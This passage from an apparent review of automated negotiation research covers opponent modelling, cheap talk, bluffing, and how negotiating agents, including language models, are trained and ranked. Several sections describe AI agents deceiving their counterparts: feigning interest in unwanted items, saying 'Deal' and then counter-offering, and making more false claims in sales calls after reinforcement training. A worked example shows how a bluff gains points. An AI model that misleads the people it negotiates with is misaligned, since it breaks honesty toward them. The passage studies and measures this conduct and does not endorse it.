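The simplest models count what the opponent asks for. Suppose B makes four offers. It asks for three books in each of the first three and two in the last, the ball every time, and two hats, then one, then none in the last two. In total, B has asked for 11 of a possible 12 books, 4 of 4 balls and 3 of 8 hats. A frequency-based model therefore ranks hats as B's lowest priority, which is correct. The model assumes only that players give up what they value least, but it gives only a rough ranking, and B can distort that ranking by repeatedly asking for something it doesn't want.

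A Bayesian model assigns a probability to each possible valuation and raises the probability of those that make the opponent's offers look reasonable. Hindriks and Tykhonov developed a well-known version for negotiations over several issues. Judging what is reasonable requires an assumption about how opponents concede. If A expects B's demands to fall by 1 point per offer, the valuation that best fits the four offers is 1 for a book, 1 for a hat and 5 for the ball. Only the value for the hats is correct. Another method, in a list of opponent models kept by TU Delft, estimates the importance of each issue from changes between offers, assuming that players make bigger concessions later.

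An opponent that knows about these assumptions can easily exploit them. For ANAC's 2026 Automated Negotiation League, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* announced rewards both for the deal an agent made and for how well it deceived its opponent.

### Learning the model from play

Li and colleagues replaced hand-written assumptions with a neural network. They describe the method in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which they published in a revised form in 2025. Their agent plans by simulating how the game might continue, much as the chess and Go program AlphaZero does. In chess the program can see the whole board, but here it can't simulate B's replies without knowing what B wants. On each turn, the agent therefore does the following:

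1. A network takes the agent's own values and the offers so far, and gives a probability for each set of values the other player might have.
2. The agent draws one set of values from these probabilities. It also uses Bayes' rule to draw a likely opponent strategy from the ones it has prepared for.
3. It simulates the rest of the game, with two more networks suggesting moves and estimating what unfinished games are worth.
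4. It repeats the last two steps many times and makes the move that the simulations chose most often.

The first network learns from practice games, in which the training program has access to the other player's true values. The opponents come from a growing population. In each cycle, the program trains an agent to do well against a mixture of existing agents, adds it to the population and chooses a new mixture. Some versions chose the mixture using Nash's bargaining solution. None of the agents learned from records of human play.

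Li and colleagues compared the network with other ways of guessing values in games against three automated opponents. At first it did about as well as picking values at random, but with more data it matched agents that had the exact probabilities or could see the opponent's values. A network may be unnecessary in smaller games, where Li and Wellman computed the probabilities exactly with Bayes' rule by assuming that opponents followed a known policy.

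The trials with people used five agents. Four combined search with the training method above, and the fifth, the "independent" agent, had learned by playing against itself without search. In all, 129 people played 547 games for money, and 96.2% of the games ended in a deal. The table gives average points, counting games without a deal as zero.

| Agent | Person's points | Agent's points | Average of the two |
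|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

People playing each other averaged 6.93. The fair agent scored close to this, and people who played it did better than people who played another person. The independent agent, which had no explicit model of its opponent, scored highest among the agents, but its margin over the cooperative agent was small enough to be chance.

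These results do not isolate the effect of opponent modelling. The agents differed in their goals as well as in how they planned, and no agent played people both with and without its opponent model. The fair and cooperative agents both searched for deals with a high Nash product, and that goal may explain more of their success than their inferences do.

Li and colleagues also found that results against other agents did not always hold with people. The cooperative agent's Nash product fell from 44.51 with agents to 41.35 with people, perhaps because it had learned conventions that only agents use. The independent agent's Nash product rose from 23.48 to 38.12. A model that is accurate for the opponents it trained on can therefore be less suitable for others.

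### Prompting a language model through the inference

*Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to get language models to do this reasoning without training them. Its prompts led each model through a fixed workflow. The model starts by treating all the opponent's possible valuations as equally likely. It then proposes the division that is best for itself among those that might be envy-free. If the opponent refuses, the model revises its beliefs and tries again.

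In the worked example, A would open by demanding everything except the ball. This split is worth 9 points to A and is envy-free if the ball is worth at least 5 points to B, as it is in five of the 14 valuations. The workflow thus starts with a high demand and concedes as it learns about B's values.

Hua and colleagues tested it on 44 games from "Deal or No Deal" in which the players placed similar values on the items. Each model played a copy of itself. The best possible average total was 12.48 points.

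| Model | Deals without workflow | Total points | Deals with workflow | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 11.11 | 100% | 12.11 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 7.14 | 100% | 12.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 5.70 | 100% | 12.31 |

The models ruled out about 70% of the possible valuations. Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the true valuation among the rest in 95% of cases. Opus did so in only 80%, although it reached the best deals. Hua and colleagues explain that several valuations often lead to the same best division, so a model can find the right deal even when it is wrong about the values. A's inference about the hats works in the same way.

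The models may not have learned mainly from refusals. The formula for revising beliefs allows for an opponent rejecting a fair offer in the hope of a better one, so with the setting that Hua and colleagues used, a refusal rules out only the valuations for which the offer was already the opponent's best fair deal. The models could also chat, and in a negotiation that the study prints in full, one says that the balls have no value to it and the other that the books are "not very valuable" to it. Much of the apparent inference may have come from opponents truthfully disclosing their values. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a rational opponent and is vulnerable to deception.

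When only one side used the workflow, the side without it usually did better. For example, in the first player's role, Sonnet scored 4.88 with the workflow, while its partner scored 6.57 without it. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the workflow's emphasis on fairness, which led the agent to make generous offers that a selfish partner could accept without reciprocating.

The researchers also concluded that Sonnet faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by dropping the workflow, but both do worse if both drop it. That conclusion depends on a score of 5.07 for a second player that used the workflow when the first did not. Elsewhere the study gives this score as 5.70, which fits the reported total. With 5.70, the second player does slightly better by keeping the workflow, so there is no prisoner's dilemma. But the difference is only 0.13 points over 44 games, too small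 to show whether the dilemma exists.

### What happens when agents know the values

An agent that infers values perfectly would know exactly what the other side wants. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested the effect of this knowledge by giving it to language models directly. The ten models were four of OpenAI's GPT models and two each of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok models. In most tests, each model negotiated with copies of itself.

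The study's trading game is similar to the pool game, except that the players own the items at the start and keep them if there is no deal. In the main version, there are two types of resource, and each player has more of the one that the other prefers. Both can see who owns what. The players exchange up to eight messages and can make up to three proposals each. Erdogan and colleagues ran each model through 90 such markets at three levels of disclosure:

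- "Least": players know only their own values.
- "Coarse": players also know which resource the other prefers.
- "Full": players also know the other's exact values.

The table shows how much of the largest possible total gain four of the models achieved.

| Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

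Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, while Grok 4.3 did better. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 were already near the maximum when they knew only the rankings, so exact values could hardly help them find better trades. GPT-6 Luna and Sonnet 5 had much more room to improve.

An example with values from the study's range shows how knowing more about the other side's values can reduce the players' combined gain. A owns two units of X and one of Y, and B owns one of X and two of Y. X is worth 45 to A and 95 to B, while Y is worth 55 to A and 5 to B. If they swap two X for two Y, A gains 20 and B gains 180, the largest possible total. If A instead gives one X for two Y, A gains 65 and B gains 85, so the total falls from 200 to 150. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain from this second trade. Knowing only that B prefers X isn't enough to tell whether B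 would accept, because B would lose if it valued X at 55 and Y at 45.

Erdogan and colleagues call a counter-offer extractive if, compared with the previous offer, it raises the proposer's gain but lowers the other player's gain and the total. In markets where B had more to gain from such offers, giving GPT-6 Sol exact values raised its average number of extractive counter-offers from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, and A's fell by 22.5%.

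Extractive offers do not fully explain the losses, however. GPT-6 Luna made more of these offers when it had exact values, yet its total gains rose. The prompt may also have encouraged such offers, because it told players to seek the highest payoff the other would probably accept, to work out the other's gain when they had exact values, and not to treat equal gains as a goal. The losses therefore show what can happen when agents pursue only their own interests, and a more cooperative prompt might produce different results.

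In a separate test with four models, another copy of the model acted as a mediator, proposing trades to maximise the total gain. Both players had to approve them. The mediator did best with exact values and came close to the maximum. When the players bargained directly in the same markets, rankings worked better than exact values. Exact values helped the models find good trades, but self-interested bargainers also used them to claim more.

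The advantage of rankings disappeared when there were more things to trade. With ten types of resource, exact values led to better proposals from all ten models and higher total gains for nine of them, while GPT-6 Sol's gains were nearly unchanged. GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8% of the maximum with rankings to 80.4% with exact values. Ten resources create far more possible trades to search through, and swapping everything that each side had plenty of achieved only 43% to 72% of the maximum. This test used only six basic markets, each with two sets of resource names, and adding resources also changed the opportunities for extraction. The pool game has three types of item, so we can't directly infer from either result how its players would respond.

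Talking could partly make up for not being told the other side's values. When Erdogan and colleagues raised the limit from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose by 30.6 percentage points when it knew only its own values, but by only 2.8 points when it had full information. Eight of the ten models benefited more from the extra messages when they started with the least information. This is indirect evidence that the models learned about each other by talking, although longer talks also gave them more chances to make offers.

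The study also had buyers and sellers haggle over a single item. Under coarse disclosure, they knew only that a profitable price existed. When there was time for only one offer and one reply, the starting role mattered much more under full disclosure. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 68.8% of the gain under coarse disclosure and 97.3% under full disclosure, while the share of sellers who could only reply fell from 27.4% to 0.4%. With six messages and full disclosure, sellers took 74.5% when they started and 32.6% when the buyer did.

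Delay carries no penalty here and the starter also makes the last offer, so in theory the starter should take almost all of the gain. Grok 4.7 came closest, and its sellers took 98.7% when they started. Most models divided the gain more evenly when they had longer to talk. With four messages, exact information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3% but made the agreed prices much more one-sided.

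In a third game, three buyers and three sellers each named a price simultaneously and could not revise it. Exact information led every model's sellers to ask for prices further above their costs, and total gains fell for nine of the ten models. For Claude Opus 5.5, they fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum. The prices matched the right buyers and sellers, but the buyers often offered less than the sellers asked.

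Erdogan and colleagues caution that they chose markets with particular features, gave the agents clear goals and fixed values, and did not measure how much a model's play varies across repeats of the same market. Differences of a few percentage points could therefore be partly due to chance. But some of the pattern held when models traded with different models instead of copies of themselves. Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 still gained from exact values, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash still lost when one side had more scope for extraction.

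People also divide things differently when they know each other's payoffs, as Roth and Malouf found in *Game-Theoretic Models and the Role of Information in Bargaining* (1979). Pairs of players divided lottery tickets, but each player had a different prize to win. Nash's solution doesn't depend on the scale of payoffs, so it gives each player half the tickets whatever the prizes are. Players who knew only their own prize tended to split the tickets evenly. When both knew both prizes, they moved towards giving more tickets to the player with the smaller prize. In some games the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, so a split of 75 to 25 would have made their expected winnings equal.

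When people knew the prizes, they had a second idea of what was fair, which helped the player who stood to win less. In the trading game, knowing the exact values often helped whichever player was better placed to extract more. This difference may be partly due to the instructions, since the models were told to maximise their own gain, while the people were free to care about equality.

It also matters who has the information. Roth and Murnighan found in 1982 that agreements moved towards equal winnings mainly when the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes. Among the language models, the benefit depended on who made the first offer. When there was time for only one offer and the seller made it, telling the seller the buyer's value raised the seller's gain for all ten models. When the buyer made the offer, this information didn't help the seller with nine of the ten models, and sometimes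 reduced the seller's gain.

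## Messages, bluffing and honesty

An offer in the pool game commits the player who makes it, because the other player can accept it, but a remark such as "I really need the books" does not. Economists call such remarks cheap talk. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of research on AI agents that learn to communicate, lists three defining properties of cheap talk: sending a message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff, the message does not bind the sender to any action, and the receiver cannot verify it.

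Cheap talk can still be informative. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied a model in which one person sends a message about something only they know, and another person then chooses an action that affects both. If the two want nearly the same action, the message can convey roughly what the sender knows. As their interests diverge, the sender can credibly convey only broader categories, and beyond a certain point the receiver should ignore the message. Players in the pool game share some interests, so this result does not rule out useful talk between them.

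In Lewis and colleagues' version, everything the players say is cheap talk, even "deal", because each player enters the final division separately. "Deal" is still fairly reliable, since a player who then enters a different division scores zero, but no such penalty discourages false statements about values.

### Why A might pretend to want the books

In the running example, a book is worth 1 point to A, a hat 3 and the ball 1, while B values them at 2, 1 and 2. Suppose A truthfully says that it mainly wants the hats. B can then offer A the hats and keep everything else, which gives A 6 points and B 8.

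Suppose A instead claims to value the books highly, and asks for all of them and both hats. B refuses, because it would get only the ball. A then offers to give up the three books if it gets the hats and the ball. The books are worth only 3 points to A but 6 to B, so B may see this as a big concession and give up the ball in return. If B agrees, the scores are (7, 6), and A has gained 1 point by pretending while B has lost 2.

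B should ask whether A would have said the same thing if it were untrue. A would have, so the remark alone is no evidence. But B can test it by offering A two books and nothing else. B would then get 6 points, as many as it gets when the bluff succeeds. A player who valued a book at 3 points, a hat at 0 and the ball at 1 would also get 6, and might well accept. The real A would get only 2 and would probably refuse, which would suggest that it had been exaggerating.

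A's messages are more believable if A has no later chance to change the deal. Suppose A sends one message and B then makes a final offer. B wants to give away as little as it can, so it offers one hat if A asks for hats and one book if A asks for books. A gets 3 points by telling the truth and 1 by lying, so it has a reason to be honest about which items it wants. It has no such reason to be honest about how much it needs, because it would like B to think it needs more whatever its values are. If the bargaining continues after the message, A can ask for books first and trade them for hats later, so even its claim about which items it wants becomes doubtful.

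Offers can mislead too, but they carry a risk. If A offered to take only the three books, B might accept and leave A with 3 points. Asking for the books as well as the hats doesn't carry that risk, so B should infer less from it.

### Silence, emphasis and false statements

A player can hide its values by saying nothing about them, by drawing attention to the wrong items or by stating something false. An experimenter who knows the true values can detect some of this, but not all.

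| What A does | Kind of conduct | What A's true values establish |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentions that it likes hats | withholding | A kept its main interest to itself, as the rules allow |
| Asks for the books and later gives them up | misleading emphasis, perhaps | the books were worth little to A, but not why it asked for them |
| Says that a book is worth more to it than a hat | false statement | the statement is false |
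| Says it will never take less than 8 points, then takes 7 | a bluff or a change of mind | nothing either way |

To call an agent's false statement a lie, an experimenter needs evidence that it was deliberate, since models can also make false statements by mistake. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, found that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, often invented items or changed its own values in the middle of a game.

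Judging honesty also requires interpreting the messages. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit simulated sales calls about cars. The auditor could report a fabrication only if it could quote the agent's claim and a recorded fact that contradicted it. Exaggeration and incomplete answers did not count. By design, this rule makes false accusations unlikely but misses most misleading emphasis. For "Deal or No Deal", which it also studied, *IB-RL* reported only agreement rates and payoffs, which would not reveal a lie.

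### Agents that learned from human dialogues

Lewis and colleagues began by training a neural network to imitate the people in their data set. Given a player's items and values, it learned to predict the whole conversation word by word, and then the final division. The trained network wrote fluently but compromised too readily.

The researchers tried two ways of making the agent bargain harder. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the agent negotiated against a fixed copy of the imitating network and learned to favour whatever had earned it more points. The second left the network unchanged but added planning. Before each turn, the agent generated ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the highest average score. The table gives average points for the agent and then its partner, counting failed negotiations as zero.

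| Agent | Against the imitating network | Deals | Against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1, 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3, 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3, 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent that combined both methods did very well against the network it had practised on. Against people, it earned 8.0 points when it reached a deal, but so many people walked away that it averaged no more overall than plain imitation. It tended to rephrase the same demand, which worked on the network but annoyed people.

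Lewis and colleagues also reported "numerous cases" in which their agents showed interest in an item worth nothing to them and later conceded it, and concluded that the agents had "learnt to deceive". In their printed example, the pool holds four books, two hats and a ball, and the agent values only the hats. It first offers the person the ball in return for everything else. When the person refuses, it asks for just the hats and gets them, scoring 10 to the person's 6.

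The agent never says that it values the books. It makes an excessive demand and then a smaller one, which is misleading emphasis at most. The only doubtful statement of fact comes from the person, who says that the ball is "not going to give me anything" when it is worth 2 points to them. The example also does not show that the agent planned to mislead, because an agent that had merely learned to open by asking for nearly everything would have produced the same conversation. Lewis and colleagues gave no count of such cases and did not test whether the agents did worse without the tactic.

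The combined agent also sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which was arguably a more misleading habit. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the human dialogues that people rarely go on bargaining after such words. An observer can detect this habit without knowing anyone's valuations, because the words contradict the proposal.

Training agents to maximise their score can also make their English worse. The score doesn't reward language that an outsider could understand, so two agents that learn together can drift into a private code. Lewis and colleagues saw this drift when both sides of a practice game learned at once, so they kept the partner fixed. They also trained the agent to imitate the human dialogues for one round after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

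### Agents that started without a language

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that bargained without English. They divided a pool of up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Depending on the condition, an agent could send a binding proposal, a message made of symbols with no prior meaning, or both. When proposals were closed, an agent still made them, but its partner could not see them and had to accept or refuse based on the symbols alone. A random limit of four to ten turns kept the last proposer from dictating the deal.

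Self-interested agents learned to maximise their own points, and "prosocial" agents learned to maximise the two agents' combined points. The table gives the share of the largest possible combined total, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Agents | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

The self-interested agents bargained well when proposals were visible, but symbols alone were useless to them, and they mostly sent the same one over and over. The prosocial agents did best with symbols alone. To check whether these symbols meant anything, Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the agents' hidden values from them. It predicted the second player's values correctly 81% of the time, against 20% by chance, but did little better than chance for the first player, so the second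 player had become the speaker and the first the listener.

Cao and colleagues see this as support for Crawford and Sobel's theory and for the idea that language requires cooperation. But the experiment made honest communication difficult. A self-interested agent had to invent a language with a partner who might exploit it, and it could not see the offer it was accepting. The agents also did not remember earlier games, so lying could not hurt their reputations. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated play would make messages more credible. Two language models already share English and can usually see the offers, so their messages may be informative even if each pursues only its own points.

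The prosocial results also don't mean that a shared goal always produces honest talk. In one sales experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the seller and the simulated customer a common reward, and the pair settled into habits that raised the reward without making real sales more likely. With a new simulated customer, at least one of three calls succeeded for 38.0% of customer profiles, compared with 89.6% when each side had its own reward.

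### Language models that practise on themselves

Liao and colleagues returned to books, hats and balls and trained GPT-3.5 on its own conversations. They could change the players' goal with a single number, λ. If X is a player's own score and Y its partner's, the player's reward is

X + λY.

When λ is 0, this is the usual game. When it is 1, the players have the same goal, and when it is −1, one player's gain is the other's loss. In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games. Liao and colleagues kept the conversations of players whose reward was above average, trained the model further on them, and repeated this up to ten times. They also paid 60 people, mostly according to the points they scored, to play 1,175 games against the models.

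| Goal | Partner | Average reward before and after | Deals before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points (λ = 0) | a copy of itself | 0.4, 5.8 | 6.8%, 96.4% |
| Own points (λ = 0) | people | 0.8, 4.9 | 13.3%, 76.5% |
| Shared total (λ = 1) | a copy of itself | 0.7, 12.1 | 6.8%, 91.0% |
| Shared total (λ = 1) | people | 4.6, 11.6 | 32.7%, 64.0% |

Most of this improvement came from learning to play at all. The untrained model rarely entered a division that matched its partner's. Players who cared only about their own points averaged 0.4, so any conversation that earned at least 1 point was above average, and the early rounds mainly rewarded reaching a deal. Liao and colleagues found no sign that the models had learned negotiating tactics, which would include feigned interest.

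When each model wanted only its own points, conversations grew shorter and vocabulary tended to shrink. With a shared goal, conversations became much longer and vocabulary stayed about the same or grew. Cao and colleagues found a similar difference, although shorter conversations are not necessarily less honest. At λ = −1, where in theory rational players have no use for talk, the models learned to reach agreements with their own copies but did not improve against GPT-4.

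By 2026, researchers could train both negotiators at once without degrading their language. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of small open models, Qwen-3.5 with 4 or 9 billion parameters, to play "Deal or No Deal". Each model had its own reward and updates, and sometimes practised against older versions of its partner. A penalty also discouraged each model from changing too much from its original version. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained other models against a fixed partner. The table shows how often the larger models reached a deal in 1,000 test scenarios.

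| Training | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With training partner | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen-3.5-9B as partner | 79.4% | 59.6% | 89.7% | 56.3% |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro as partner | 88.4% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| Both sides learning, agent 0 | 94.8% | 98.4% | 97.4% | 71.9% |
| Both sides learning, agent 1 | 92.9% | 92.7% | 97.4% | 70.6% |

The models that learned together reached agreements without giving everything away. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, agent 0 earned about 57% of the pool's value on average, counting failed negotiations as zero, compared with about 53% for the model trained against DeepSeek. But agent 0 reached a deal far more often with its training partner than with its own copy. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to conventions that each pair had developed, so private conventions can persist even when the messages remain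 readable.

Their car-sales experiment gives some idea of how this kind of training affects truthfulness. After imitating real calls, the 9-billion-parameter seller succeeded at least once with 62.8% of customer profiles, and its rate of claims that did not match its information about the customer's enquiry and the car was 2.5%. After the new training, these figures rose to 89.6% and 8.5%. For the smaller model, success rose from 4.8% to 53.4% and the rate of false claims from 10.3% to 28.6%. Some of the extra false claims may be mistakes, which longer or livelier calls leave more room for. Success did not require a high rate of false claims, since GLM-5.2, which had no special training, succeeded with 85.4% of profiles at a rate of 3.8%.

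### Binding offers and free talk

Negotiations held in free conversation are hard to score. If an agent writes "something like $40 would be fair", that might be an offer, a suggestion or a remark about the market. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, solve this by requiring agents to make, accept and reject offers through tool calls, which are commands that a program reads and carries out. Agents send free-form messages through a separate command. The program can then calculate payoffs and concessions without interpreting English. Wang and colleagues similarly require concrete proposals and final agreements to appear between special tags.

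Bergemann and colleagues used a game in which a buyer and a seller haggle only over the price of one item, so neither can concede on one issue to gain on another. Five models from 2025 played every pairing in both roles over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the products, some price suited both sides, while for the other 200, any deal would lose money for at least one of them.

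OpenAI's o3 did best as both buyer and seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, and then it conceded quickly. When a profitable price existed, it closed 95.6% of its sales and took 77.0% of the gain in those deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and it got the smallest share of the gain (24.3%) and closed the fewest deals (86.4%). As a buyer, o3 also got other models to sell at a loss when no profitable price existed, and GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of those cases.

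An opening price of three times cost is a numerical bluff, and the offer records capture it exactly, but they contain much less about the messages. Bergemann and colleagues did not run the tournament without messages, so nobody can tell how much o3's messages contributed to its results. Each agent also wrote reasoning that its opponent could not see. Comparing this reasoning with the agent's messages could provide some evidence of intent, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

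Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller models, Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Training them to imitate a stronger model's negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gain in most conditions but made them walk away more often. When the larger model sold to GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning raised the deal rate to 99.0%, but the model's share of the gain returned to 40.2%, almost the same as the 39.4% it had before any training. They attribute this to the reward, which gave zero points for both a sensible refusal and a loss-making deal, so the model had little reason to refuse.

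The reward also included points for valid commands and consistent offers, such as not accepting worse terms than the agent had already rejected. It gave no points for truthful messages, so if a lie about a rival buyer got a better price, training would have reinforced it.

### Is a bluff dishonest?

Much of what Lewis and colleagues called deceit in their agents could equally be seen as competent play. Both players know that the other has a reason to hide its values. People playing the game saw the on-screen instruction "Try hard to get as many points as you can!" Wang and colleagues told their agent that only its own points count, and even advised it to "concede low-value items strategically". An agent that asks for books and then gives them up is following that advice. If B understands the game, it will discount A's enthusiasm for books. In the running example, A would also lose a point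 by being fully candid, so a test that penalised every bluff would penalise skilled play.

On the other hand, an instruction to earn points doesn't require a player to lie. A player can always keep quiet about its values, so one that falsely says it values a book more than a hat has chosen to go beyond the rules' demands. Such statements may not even help, since Pan and colleagues found no correlation between this kind of conduct and payouts. The comparison with poker also depends on both players expecting bluffs. Lewis and colleagues described the people in their data set as generally honest, and they told the people who faced the agents that their partners were human, so those people had less reason than poker players to be on their guard.

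Asking for too much and then conceding is weak evidence of dishonesty, because the agent says nothing false and its goal gives it reason to bargain this way. A false statement about its own valuations is stronger evidence if the agent clearly knows them, and stronger still if the other player has no reason to expect false statements.

Researchers could add a rule against false statements about values to an agent's instructions, keep its values and opponents the same, and count the false statements again. If the agent stopped making them, it would have been bluffing because it interpreted the original instructions as allowing it. If it continued, and could still report its values correctly when asked in private, it would be much harder to call its behaviour ordinary play.

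## Measuring an agent against strong opponents

An agent's score depends on its opponents as well as on its own play. Lewis and colleagues built an agent that combined reinforcement learning with planning. It averaged 8.3 points against the network it had practised on, but only 4.6 against people. Anyone who wants to rank agents therefore has to decide which opponents should count, and how much. The usual method is a round robin, in which every agent plays every other and each opponent has the same weight in the average.

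Suppose three agents play the pool game many times. An accommodating agent looks for deals that suit both sides. An insistent agent demands a large share and concedes late, if at all. A careless agent accepts almost anything. Each row below gives one agent's average points against each opponent, including a copy of itself.

| Agent | Against accommodating | Against insistent | Against careless | Average |
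|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6.33 |
| Insistent | 9 | 4 | 10 | 7.67 |
| Careless | 7 | 2 | 7 | 5.33 |

The insistent agent wins the round robin, partly because it takes 10 points a game from the careless one. But if everyone therefore sent an insistent agent, each would average only 4 points, and anyone who switched to the accommodating agent would get 5.

The ranking also depends on which agents enter. With one accommodating agent and three copies of the insistent one, the accommodating agent averages 5.5 points and the insistent ones 5.25. If a careless agent joins, the averages become 5.8 and 6.2, which puts the insistent agents ahead even though none of the original four plays differently.

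To avoid this, researchers can treat the choice of agent as a move in a larger game, called a meta-game. Each player chooses an agent to send, and the table gives the payoffs. In equilibrium, no player can gain by sending a different agent. Here that happens when one third of opponents are accommodating and two thirds are insistent:

- accommodating: ⅓ × 7 + ⅔ × 5 = 5.67
- insistent: ⅓ × 9 + ⅔ × 4 = 5.67
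- careless: ⅓ × 7 + ⅔ × 2 = 3.67

An agent's regret is the equilibrium payoff minus what the agent earns against this mix. The accommodating and insistent agents both have zero regret, and the careless agent has a regret of 2. Adding copies of the insistent agent would not change these figures, and neither would adding many careless agents, because the equilibrium gives careless agents no weight.

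Regret does not distinguish the accommodating agent from the insistent one, and it does not measure how the opponent fares. Li and Wellman therefore also take an agent's payoff against the equilibrium mix and multiply it by the mix's payoff against that agent. In the example, this product is about 47 for the accommodating agent, 25 for the insistent one and 33 for the careless one. The careless agent scores higher than the insistent one because its opponents do so well.

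### How Li and Wellman estimate regret

In practice, nobody knows the payoffs in advance. Li and Wellman estimated them by simulation for 17 ways of producing a player for "Deal or No Deal". Fourteen used machine learning and three were simple scripts. The procedure was as follows:

1. Run each method ten times from different random starting points, because the same training method can produce players with quite different habits.
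2. Play every resulting player against every other for 20,000 games, assigning the roles at random, and record the average payoffs.
3. For each method, draw ten of its players at random, allowing repeats, and treat the method as an even mixture of them. This gives a 17-by-17 table of payoffs.
4. Find an equilibrium of that table.
5. Calculate each method's regret, and any other scores of interest.
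6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a million times, reusing the recorded payoffs.

The repetition, called bootstrapping, shows how much the results depend on which training runs happened to go well. If a method looks strong because of one lucky run, its regret will vary widely across repetitions.

A table can have several equilibria, so Li and Wellman used the one with maximum entropy, which spreads its weight most evenly over the agents. An optimisation program searches for an equilibrium of this kind by requiring that all agents with positive weight earn the same payoff and that no other agent earns more. The search is hard for large tables but manageable at this size.

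The table below shows seven of the 17 methods in the two settings that Li and Wellman used. One setting has ten rounds without discounting, and the other has 30 rounds with discounting and a random ending. The average score gives every method equal weight as an opponent.

| Method | Regret, 10 rounds | Average score, 10 rounds | Regret, 30 rounds | Average score, 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
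| R-NaD with search | 0.00 | 6.16 | 0.00 | 6.15 |
| R-NaD | 0.05 | 5.98 | 0.05 | 6.12 |
| Independent PPO with search | 0.48 | 6.09 | 0.45 | 5.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | 1.12 | 5.80 | 0.36 | 5.86 |
| Tough | 1.80 | 4.02 | 4.54 | 2.69 |
| Soft | 3.19 | 3.77 | 1.92 | 4.35 |
| Random moves | 4.27 | 2.39 | 4.16 | 2.37 |

R-NaD is a self-play method that DeepMind used for the board game Stratego. In independent PPO, each side learns separately by playing the other. A player "with search" also simulates possible continuations before each move. Fictitious co-play trains an agent to work with partners of varying skill. Tough never accepts an offer and always asks for a division that gives it the most points, while Soft accepts any offer.

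Ranking methods by average score and by regret gives mostly similar results, but some methods rank higher on one measure than on the other. In the ten-round game, independent PPO with search came third of 17 on average score and eighth on regret, while R-NaD without search came sixth on average score and third on regret. In the 30-round game, Tough had a higher average score than a player moving at random, but also higher regret. It could exploit weak opponents such as Soft, but got little from the strong ones that make up the equilibrium.

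The same four methods had the lowest regret in both settings, and three of them searched during play. Adding search to a trained player lowered its regret in every case, for example from 0.72 to 0.35 for a version of PPO in which both sides share a network. The lower-ranked methods' results depended more on the rules. Fictitious co-play tends to produce players that agree readily, which is more useful when delay reduces payoffs.

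Li and Wellman also recorded which method did best against each opponent. Several self-play methods were often the best reply to themselves, a sign that their players had adapted to their own way of playing. R-NaD with search showed the same pattern and still ranked first, so this does not always make a player weak.

### Language models in the meta-game

Smithline and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to language models in the outside-option game described at the start. Each agent was a model given a prompt that explained the bargaining situation and left to work out its own strategy. The study covered six games and nine language-model agents built on models from early 2025, including versions of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. An agent trained by reinforcement learning and several scripted agents served as baselines.

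In the game with a small pool and only language models, OpenAI's o3-mini had a regret of 0.06 points, and the other eight had regrets between 17 and 29. The scale differs from Li and Wellman's, where a player can earn at most 10 points. Since any agent in the equilibrium mix has zero regret, the equilibrium must have consisted almost entirely of o3-mini. The other agents' regrets mainly measure how much worse they would do than o3-mini when playing against o3-mini.

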